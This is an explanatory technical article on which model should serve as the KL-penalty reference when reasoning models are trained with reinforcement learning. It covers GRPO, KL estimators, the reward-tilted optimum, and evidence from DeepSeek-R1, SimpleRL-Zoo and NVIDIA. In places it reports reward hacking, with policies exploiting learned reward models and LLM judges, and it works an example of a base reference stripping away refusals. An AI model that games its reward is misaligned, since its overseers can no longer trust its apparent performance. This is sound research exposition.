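# Which model should a reasoning policy be held close to? Base, instruction-tuned and safety-tuned references for the KL penalty

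## What a reference model does in reasoning training

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers usually produce one by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and a weight update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. When the program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every possible response to a prompt.

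A reward for correct answers leaves most of a model's behaviour unspecified. The score for a maths problem is the same whether the working is in English or a mixture of languages, and it doesn't measure how the model handles a request for help with a crime. Many recipes therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a second, frozen model, called the reference. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, weighted by a coefficient β. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), the penalty should reduce drift in the model's language, over-optimisation of a flawed reward, and forgetting of earlier abilities. Some recipes set β to zero and use no reference. Recipes with a positive β require a choice of reference, and the candidate models behave very differently.

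### Three kinds of checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at some stage of training. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the resulting checkpoint is called a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

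Those later stages turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example requests and responses, which mostly teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning usually follows, in which people or other models compare pairs of responses and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style, though developers also used it early on to make models less harmful. Most instruction-tuned models have had some safety training by the time they are released.

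A safety-tuned checkpoint has had more of that last kind of training, aimed at refusals and safe conduct. The training again uses either example refusals or a reward for safe responses. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a reward in a late stage of the work described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, trained a separate model to predict the labels, and used that model's score as the reward.

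*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, follows the usual order. Fine-tuning on worked solutions turned DeepSeekMath-Base 7B into DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, and reinforcement learning then produced DeepSeekMath-RL 7B. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. It started from the Instruct model, which was also the first reference.

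### Starting checkpoint, old policy and reference

One model often fills both roles, which makes it easy to miss a distinction that much of the argument about references depends on. A training run involves three models besides the current policy, and all three can be different from one another.

The starting checkpoint supplies the weights from which the policy begins. It does its work once, at step zero.

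The old policy is the copy of the policy that generated the current batch of responses. Generating text is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the policy no longer matches the old policy. The algorithm corrects for this mismatch and limits how far one batch can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the two policies were identical when each update was computed. The *DeepSeek-R1* runs generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 portions, with one update per portion, so the old policy was 15 updates out of date by the last portion.

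The KL penalty measures how far the policy is from the reference model. The reference usually stays fixed for much longer than the old policy, often for the whole run, although the *DeepSeek-R1* recipe replaced it every 400 steps.

The old policy restrains each update, while the reference restrains the policy's total drift over training. Not all papers keep this distinction. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows the reference to be the previous iteration's policy, an initial SFT model or some other prior, so "KL to the reference" means different things in different papers.

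### The GRPO objective

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and *DeepSeek-R1* made famous, shows where each model enters. For a prompt *q*, the old policy generates a group of *G* responses $o_1,\dots,o_G$, and each receives a reward $r_i$. Training then maximises

$$
\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big\}
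$$

with

$$
\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.
$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $n_i$ is the length of response $o_i$ in tokens, $S_i$ is that response's contribution, averaged over its tokens, and $k_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence at one token. The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better a response did than the others in its group. If one response in a group of four is right, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. The ratio $\rho$ compares the policy with the old policy, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. The reference appears only inside $k$, and the starting checkpoint does not appear at all.

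When every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and only the KL term remains in the objective for that prompt. This happens on problems that the policy always solves or never solves.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and β = 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 and β = 0.001.

### Estimating the KL from sampled tokens

The divergence that the penalty is meant to capture is

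$$
\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],
$$

an average over every response *y* that the policy might write to a prompt *x*. Nobody can enumerate those responses, so training code estimates the average from the ones that the policy did write. It runs the reference over the same text, reads off the probability that the reference assigns to each token, and compares.

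The plainest estimate, known as K1, is the log-ratio itself, added up over the tokens. It is right on average but noisy, because individual values are often negative while the true divergence never is. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed a correction. Write *s* for $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ at the sampled token. The quantity *s* − 1 averages to zero under the policy, so adding it to −log *s* changes nothing on average. The sum, K3, is the $k_{i,t}$ of GRPO:

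$$
k_{i,t}=s-1-\log s .
$$

It can never be negative, since the logarithm of *s* never exceeds *s* − 1.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference gives the first 0.25 and the second 0.75. K1 is 0.69 when the policy picks the first token and −0.41 when it picks the second. K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both estimators average 0.144, which is the true divergence, but the K3 values are much closer to it. In one of Schulman's tests, on two nearly identical bell curves, the spread of K1 was 20 times the true divergence, while the spread of K3 was 1.42 times.

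### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

GRPO subtracts its KL estimate directly in the training objective, or loss. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which it descends, puts the penalty into the reward instead. Each token *t* in PPO earns

$$
r_t=r_\varphi(q,o_{\le t})-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})},
$$

where $r_\varphi$ is the score from the reward model.

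DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-R1* that this matters for reasoning. PPO maximises the total reward over a response, so it penalises the total KL, which accumulates over more tokens in a longer response. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token and β is 0.001, a response of 200 tokens loses 0.002 of reward, while one of 20,000 tokens loses 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. This discourages long reasoning. The GRPO objective above divides by the length of the response, so the penalty is an average per token and does not have this effect.

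DeepSeek says only that PPO's placement of the KL penalty may have this effect, and its experiment does not settle the point. The paper compares PPO and GRPO on MATH problems, but the PPO setting it varies is the λ of the advantage calculation, not the placement of the penalty. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at its common default of 0.95 and nearly matched it with λ at 1.0. The KL between two distributions over whole responses is also a sum over tokens, so a penalty that grows with length is part of the textbook objective, and GRPO departs from that objective by averaging.

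A less visible but probably more important difference is in the gradient, because an estimate of the KL can be right on average and still push the weights in the wrong direction. K3 in the loss pushes each sampled token up in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, so a token that is very unlikely under the reference gets almost no push and loses ground only because other tokens gain more. K1 in the reward pushes the same token down with a force that grows with the log-ratio. *A Comedy of Estimators* finds that, of four combinations of estimator and placement, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. In training runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, K3 in the reward led to collapse. K3 in the loss trained stably despite its bias, but K1 in the reward produced better models, both on the maths used in training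 and on other tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends putting the KL in the reward until software libraries correct the loss version.

Zhang and colleagues found another discrepancy. GRPO averages its KL term over tokens from the old policy. Once the policy has changed, that term should be weighted by $\rho$, as the reward term already is, but GRPO omits the weight. A result obtained with "GRPO plus a KL penalty" is therefore evidence about a particular approximation, and only indirectly about the objective whose solution comes next.

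### The optimum

Set the approximations aside and ask what a perfect optimiser would do. For a single prompt, the task is to find the distribution π over responses that maximises

$$
J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).
$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of the answer. Define

$$
\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},
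$$

where *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. Put this into *J* and the reference cancels:

$$
J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).
$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls π\* the reward-tilted reference. It is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. π\* stays close to the reference when β is large and concentrates on the responses with the highest reward when β is small.

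*Z* cancels from the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so responses with equal reward keep the relative odds the reference gave them. Dymetman's smallest example has five possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are correct. As β shrinks, the optimal policy's probabilities for the correct responses approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which are in the same proportions as before. Among equally correct answers, everything the reward does not measure, such as the language or tone of the working, therefore comes from the reference.

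A response to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero, because no multiplier can raise it. Language models almost never assign an exact zero, so in practice the penalty discourages unlikely responses but almost never rules them out. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference is right one time in a million, the optimal policy is right half the time at β ≈ 0.07 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.04. At the values of β in common use, then, the formula lets the policy strongly favor almost any response to which the reference gives even a very small probability.

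When every response gets the same reward, the factor exp(reward/β) is constant and cancels with *Z*. The optimal policy is then the reference model, for any β above zero.

### Two worked examples

With a 0-or-1 reward, the formula reduces to a single line. If the reference is right with probability *p*, the optimum is right with probability

$$
p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-p)+p\,e^{1/\beta}} .
$$

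If the reference is right 20% of the time, then at β = 1 the multiplier is 2.718 and accuracy rises to 0.544 / (0.8 + 0.544), or about 40%. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,026 and accuracy rises to 99.98%.

The effect of a given β also depends on the reference. Dymetman calculates that for the optimal policy to answer correctly 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Replacing a base model with a stronger instruction-tuned one without adjusting β therefore also changes how often the optimal policy is right. Lambert recounts that the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human preferences to language models avoided this problem by setting a target KL and using a controller to raise or lower β to reach it. Most current work uses a small constant β or no KL penalty.

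The second example concerns behaviour that the reward doesn't affect. Suppose a policy refuses a certain harmful prompt 95% of the time, and the reference is a base model that refuses it 10% of the time. If training applies the KL penalty on this prompt and the reward doesn't depend on the response, the optimal refusal rate is 10%, whatever the policy's current rate. With enough training, a penalty that many people consider conservative would therefore remove most of the refusals. With a safety-tuned reference that refuses 99% of the time, the same penalty would raise the policy's refusal rate from 95% to 99%.

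The pull is weak in absolute terms. If we count only whether a response refuses, the divergence between refusal rates of 95% and 10% is about 2.0 nats (KL measured with the natural logarithm). At β = 0.001, that is a penalty of 0.002 in reward. The pull determines the result in the example because nothing opposes it. With a reward of 1 for refusing and β = 0.1, the optimal refusal rate would be 99.96% even with the base model as reference.

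### Why real runs stop short

No actual run reaches π\*, because training ends after a limited number of updates and the policy can learn only from the responses it produces. If the policy starts from the same weights as the earlier reference that is right one time in a million, only about one in 16,000 groups of 64 responses will contain a right answer. In practice, then, training will not achieve the near-certain success that the formula allows at β = 0.04. Because training stops before the optimum, the starting checkpoint can also influence the final policy, even though it does not appear in the formula for π\*.

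Dymetman distinguishes this optimisation gap from a representation gap, where no setting of the network's weights reproduces π\* exactly. He illustrates it with a model small enough to compute in full, which writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its last token matches its first. The policy conditions only on the preceding token, so it cannot represent the ideal solution. At β = 0.1 it put 97% of its probability on a single correct sequence and almost none on six others that should have had about 49% between them. The formula preserves the reference's odds among correct answers, but this policy did not. A large language model is far less limited than this toy, and Dymetman's extension of the result to real training is a qualitative prediction. Still, the result counts against relying on a very small β to preserve variety.

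The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update computed on an algebra problem can change how the model responds to a prompt that never appears in training.

### Which models can serve

The reference has to score exactly the tokens that the policy produced. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a widely used machine-learning library, states that the KL estimate requires both models' log-probabilities on the same tokens and is unbiased only if those tokens are samples from the policy. The two models must therefore share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into numbered tokens. Models from different families generally cut the same sentence in different places, so in practice the choice is limited to related models: the base model, its instruction-tuned version, and any models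 that others have trained from either.

Even within one model family, the policy and the reference can use different formats. Instruction-tuned models use special markers around each turn of a conversation, and a base model's pretraining data may have contained few or none of them. The base model's probabilities at those points may therefore be close to arbitrary. The penalty does not score the markers in the prompt, but it does score the one that closes the assistant's turn, because the policy generates it. If the policy gives that marker a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it one in a million, that token alone adds 13.8 nats to the K1 sum, as much as 1,380 tokens at 0.01 nats each, for a difference unrelated to reasoning. A plain-text template, like the one DeepSeek wrote for training directly from its base model, reduces the problem.

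The reference also takes memory and compute, since it is a second full model that must process every response. DeepSeek's system loads it for that step and then moves it out of the processors' memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids the second copy. It freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them, so switching the additions off restores the starting checkpoint, which can then score the responses without extra memory. Any other reference has to be loaded separately. That convenience is one reason published experiments so often use the starting checkpoint as the reference, and so those experiments rarely show which of the two roles produced a result.

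## The case for the base model as reference

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for starting reinforcement learning from a base model, without the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. People tend to write down the route that succeeded and leave out their checking and second thoughts, so a model that imitates them has few examples of either to learn from. A model that copies human reasoning is also unlikely to find a method that people don't use. Without that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning can search everything the model might write for whatever earns the reward.

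DeepSeek makes this argument about which model to start training from, but it can be extended to the choice of reference. The optimal policy keeps the reference's odds among equally rewarded responses, so if the reference was trained on short, tidy solutions, the policy will give more probability to such solutions among the correct ones. With the base model as reference, the mix of styles comes from pretraining instead.

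An invented example suggests that the argument for the base model is much stronger when choosing the starting checkpoint than when choosing the reference. Suppose that a base model writes "wait", a word that often opens a correction, once in 1,000 tokens, and that fine-tuning on tidy solutions has cut this to once in 100,000. A group of 16 responses of 1,000 tokens each will contain 16 instances on average if the policy starts from the base model, but only 0.16 if it starts from the fine-tuned one, so training will rarely have an instance to reinforce. Now suppose the policy has learned to write "wait" with a probability of 0.1 at some point where the two candidate references still give it their original low probabilities. The log-ratio at that token is 4.6 against the base model and 9.2 against the fine-tuned one. At β = 0.001 the penalties are about 0.005 and 0.009, so the choice of reference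 makes little difference when a correct answer is worth 1.

### The R1-Zero run

The best-known test of the argument is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning first. The base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this run because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

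Each update used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and β was 0.001. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens after that. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. These figures are pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 processors.

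The reasoning changed as well. DeepSeek counted ten words that tend to accompany reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found them five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The longer cap was introduced at about the same time, and DeepSeek credits it with a jump in both accuracy and length, so it may partly explain why "wait" became common.

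R1-Zero's KL penalty used DeepSeek-V3-Base as the reference for only the first 400 steps, or 3.8% of the run. DeepSeek then replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the last reference was the policy from step 10,000. The penalty therefore did not hold R1-Zero close to its base model over the whole run. DeepSeek gave up that closeness deliberately. Its stated reason was that the policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances room for exploration against stability.

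The formula for the optimal policy shows how much the schedule loosens the penalty. Suppose that every stretch of 400 steps reached its optimum. Each stretch would multiply the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, and after 26 stretches the policy would be

$$
\pi_{26}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{26\,r(y)/\beta}.
$$

This is the optimum for a fixed base reference with a β of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. In this ideal case, the odds between equally rewarded responses would be the same as in the base model. Real training also shifts behaviour that the reward does not measure, possibly including R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese. If DeepSeek replaces the reference after such a shift, the new reference has the shift too, and the penalty then discourages a return to the base model's behaviour.

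R1-Zero is strong evidence that a large base model is a sufficient starting point. But DeepSeek reports no matching run with the base model as a fixed reference, or with the KL coefficient β set to zero, so R1-Zero provides little evidence about which reference to use.

Other teams soon accepted the argument for starting from a base model, but most saw no need to stay near it afterwards. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of early attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists five projects that started from base models and left out the KL term: Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo. The two projects it lists as keeping the term, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

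Their accuracy did not obviously suffer. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a smaller base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the same β and the same 400-step schedule as R1-Zero. The survey lists that model at 47.0% on AIME 2024. Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1% and DAPO 50.0% from the same base model with no reference at all. The three runs differed in data and algorithm, so the gaps do not measure the effect of the penalty. (For R1-Zero itself the survey gives 71.0%, lower than the 77.9% in DeepSeek's paper.)

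### What is in the pretraining data

A base model is appealing partly because it supposedly reflects raw human text, though this is only roughly true of recent models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text. But DeepSeek also found that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and it accepts that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. It doesn't estimate how many such answers there were.

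The training data also included a lot of maths and code, with many examples of step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek thinks this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This weakens the argument's contrast with supervised fine-tuning, because DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on many worked solutions, some of them generated by a chatbot. However, these were a small part of the data, and nobody had chosen them as ideal answers to requests.

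Using a base model trained on recent web text as the reference has mixed consequences. The model probably gives some probability to a chatbot's manner, and perhaps to its refusals, because both appear on the web. But nobody chose how much, and the amount will differ from one base model to the next.

The Qwen2.5 models, which many of the early replications used, are even further from being models of raw text. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that they were pretrained extensively on synthetic data, and that the base models could follow instructions and check their own work before any reinforcement learning. Results from Qwen2.5 may therefore be weak evidence about base models in general.

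### Ten base models under nearly the same recipe

Zeng and colleagues tested how far the R1-Zero result depends on the base model. They trained ten base models with GRPO, each on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. Weaker models got easier problems and, in most cases, a simpler prompt. The KL coefficient β was 0.0001 for models of up to 14 billion parameters and 0.001 for the two larger ones.

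The table gives each model's average over six maths benchmarks and its score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its response. All scores are percentages.

| Base model | β | Maths, before → after | IF-Eval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | 0.0001 | 5.3 → 18.6 | 13.5 → 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0001 | 10.6 → 22.0 | 16.1 → 25.1 |
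| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.0001 | 11.3 → 29.2 | 11.5 → 16.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 27.6 → 49.6 | 17.4 → 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0001 | 12.1 → 20.9 | 9.6 → 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0001 | 18.5 → 36.1 | 15.2 → 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 40.3 → 55.2 | 21.3 → 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0001 | 37.2 → 59.5 | 14.1 → 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0001 | 43.2 → 56.8 | 22.9 → 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.001 | 45.9 → 61.9 | 24.6 → 31.2 |

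Every model improved at maths, but their responses changed in different ways. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label reasoning behaviours in the responses. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking results and abandoning failed approaches rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already showed these behaviours often before training and changed little. Mistral-v0.1-7B produced longer responses, but many were incoherent text in several languages that ran to the length limit. Some of the measured gain probably came from models learning to stop after answering, which the base models often failed to do before training.

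The weaker models were easy to destabilize. When the reward subtracted a point for an answer outside the required box, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. R1-Zero also had a format reward, but it started from a far larger base model and trained without trouble. Training also broke down for Mistral-v0.1-7B on the hardest problems, where it almost never earned a reward. A broad distribution helps the search only if the model produces correct answers often enough to reinforce them.

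It is hard to say what the KL coefficient contributed, because Zeng and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems, the format reward, the number of responses per prompt and the sampling temperature, but left β at its default values. Their paper does not identify the reference model, but it was probably the base checkpoint that each run began from. The pull towards it seems to have been very weak. At β = 0.0001, a policy that has drifted by 0.1 nats per token incurs a penalty of 0.00001, while the advantages that drive learning are around 1. The two models with the larger β gained as much at maths as most of the others, and one of them, Mistral-Small-24B, acquired new reasoning behaviours on a large scale. Size and β changed together, so their effects cannot be separated, but the results show that a policy can still move far from the base model at a β of 0.001.

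Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct, gives further evidence of this. On two competition benchmarks, the trained Mistral-Small-24B beat its base model by 13 to 30 points at every *k* up to 128. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training did more than rerank answers the base model already gave. That may be too strong, because 128 attempts will usually miss a solution that the base model writes once in 10,000 tries, and reinforcement learning could have made such a solution common. Either way, the trained policy regularly did things that its base model rarely did. So if we choose a base model as the reference for its exploration, successful training still involves moving the policy away from it.

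### Does fine-tuning narrow the search?

The most direct evidence for DeepSeek's argument also comes from Zeng and colleagues. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of requests and responses, then ran the same reinforcement learning on copies saved along the way. The final average maths score was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 48.2% after 10 steps of fine-tuning, 44.6% after 20 steps (only about 10,000 examples), 38.9% after 200 and 34.4% after 1,000, and it stayed at about 34% from there. Scores dropped more on harder problems. Between no fine-tuning and 4,000 steps, GSM8K accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.7%, while AIME accuracy fell from 16.7% to 2.1%.

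Fine-tuning on maths examples had a similar effect. Training on about 15,000 short worked solutions gave the model a better start in reinforcement learning, but it levelled off at a lower accuracy and with shorter responses than the copy that began from the base model. When the fine-tuning lasted 500 steps, the model's checking and enumeration of cases declined late in reinforcement learning.

These large effects fit the claim that imitation suppresses reflection. However, they come from one base model, and the OpenHermes scores are the best that each copy reached within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, which may be too few for a copy that improves slowly at first to catch up. The starting checkpoint was probably also the KL reference, in which case the experiment changed both at once. With β at only 0.001, the change in starting checkpoint is more likely to have caused the effects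 than the change in reference.

The type of example used in fine-tuning seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself. OpenHermes responses and short worked solutions contain little visible reflection, the same fault that DeepSeek finds in human answers. Long reasoning traces seem to have a different effect. The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes two models descended from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Oat-Zero-7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B first learned from long traces written by DeepSeek-R1, which took it to 55.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 69.8%. The comparison is loose, because the traces also passed on ability from a much larger model and the two teams used different training data. Still, a model that had imitated thousands of examples gained 14 points from reinforcement learning, which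 is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervised fine-tuning in general closes off exploration.

DeepSeek's own results are mixed. A version trained on a few thousand edited reasoning traces before reinforcement learning scored 74.0% on AIME, slightly below R1-Zero, but beat R1-Zero by 63.5% to 50.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

### What a base reference cannot supply

A KL penalty can only preserve behaviour that the reference has. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, while DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned model built on the same base, scored 86.1%. On ArenaHard, which uses another model to judge responses to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5%. Maths training helps models follow instructions a little, since all ten models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* improved on IF-Eval by between 3 and 9 points, but the best reached only 31.2%.

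Similarly, a base model may have picked up some refusals from the web, but nobody has trained it to refuse reliably, and R1-Zero's reward covered only reasoning problems. A policy that starts from the base model has no safety training to lose, but a base reference can lower the refusal rate of a policy that starts from an instruction-tuned model, as in the earlier worked example.

Defenders of the base model can reply that conversation and safety belong to later stages of training, and that protecting them while the model learns to reason is wasteful. DeepSeek's results support this. After further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IF-Eval and 92.3% on ArenaHard.

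DeepSeek's method limits how far the reply applies. DeepSeek collected correct solutions that R1-Zero had written, had annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more readable style, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the result instead of training R1-Zero further. R1-Zero's poor conversation mattered little for supplying reasoning examples. But once the new model had learned to follow instructions, it went through more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and a base reference at that stage would have pulled it away from what the fine-tuning had just taught it.

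## The case for an instruction-tuned or reasoning-tuned reference

The main alternative to the base model is the fine-tuned model that the policy starts from. This was the usual reference before reasoning models, when reinforcement learning on language models mostly meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on its scores.

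The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for a KL penalty in RLHF, which is that a policy may exploit the reward model's errors if it maximises only the learned reward. Developers collect the reward model's training data under a reference policy, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes, so the scores are most reliable on text that this policy might plausibly write. A high score on very different text may mean little, which is why the reference is often the SFT model.

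Even in this setting, the penalty may not work very well. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Grades from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, showed similar exploitation of the judge at every weight.

The KL penalty was originally meant to keep the policy near the data that trained the reward model. That reason mostly disappears when a program checks the answer, because a correct final answer is correct however unusual the working. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* concludes that developers can drop the penalty and save the memory that the reference takes up. But many reasoning recipes still use a learned reward somewhere. The last reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based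 rewards only in the final 400, because DeepSeek found that more steps with those rewards could lead the policy to exploit them. DeepSeek reports no increase in the penalty coefficient, β.

### Behaviour that the answer check ignores

The remaining argument for a tuned reference is that it has learned behaviour that a correctness reward doesn't measure, such as stopping after the answer, following instructions about form, and keeping a conversational manner. A base model mostly hasn't learned these. If a checker reads only the boxed answer, for example, the optimal policy stops after a correct answer only as reliably as the reference does.

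On this view, the penalty should be stronger when the checkpoint is better, and some developers set it that way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes two training stages, the first with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The second started from the resulting model and raised the coefficient to 0.01 to avoid moving far from it.

Developers can also reward these behaviours directly. For instance, a penalty for responses that never end encourages the policy to finish its responses, whichever reference is used. The case for a tuned reference is therefore strongest for behaviour that nobody has thought to reward or that is hard to score.

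### NVIDIA's argument for keeping the penalty

By 2025 several well-known recipes had dropped the KL term, usually on the grounds that a policy naturally moves far from its reference as it learns to write long chains of thought. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA observe that this argument often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their starting checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from examples produced by DeepSeek-R1 to write coherent reasoning. They argue that a penalty is still useful for such a model because it keeps training stable and preserves variety in the policy's output.

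The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't fit all four works that Liu and colleagues cite. One is the Skywork series, whose maths model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces before reinforcement learning, so at least one team had already argued against the penalty while working with a reasoning-tuned model.

NVIDIA set β to 0.0001 and trained on about 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training used about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs. Compared with the starting model, the final model improved by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding, 54.8% in logic puzzles, 25.1% in science and 18.1% in instruction following. (Elsewhere the same report gives 15.7% for maths and 22.0% for instruction following.)

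These gains are evidence for the whole recipe, and the penalty was only a small part of it. To isolate the penalty, Liu and colleagues compared plain GRPO (β = 0) with GRPO at β = 0.0001 and with two other methods of maintaining entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell sharply early in training with plain GRPO, and all three methods reduced the fall. The comparison tracks entropy but not benchmark scores. It also uses a single reference, so it can't show that a reasoning-tuned reference maintains entropy better than another model would.

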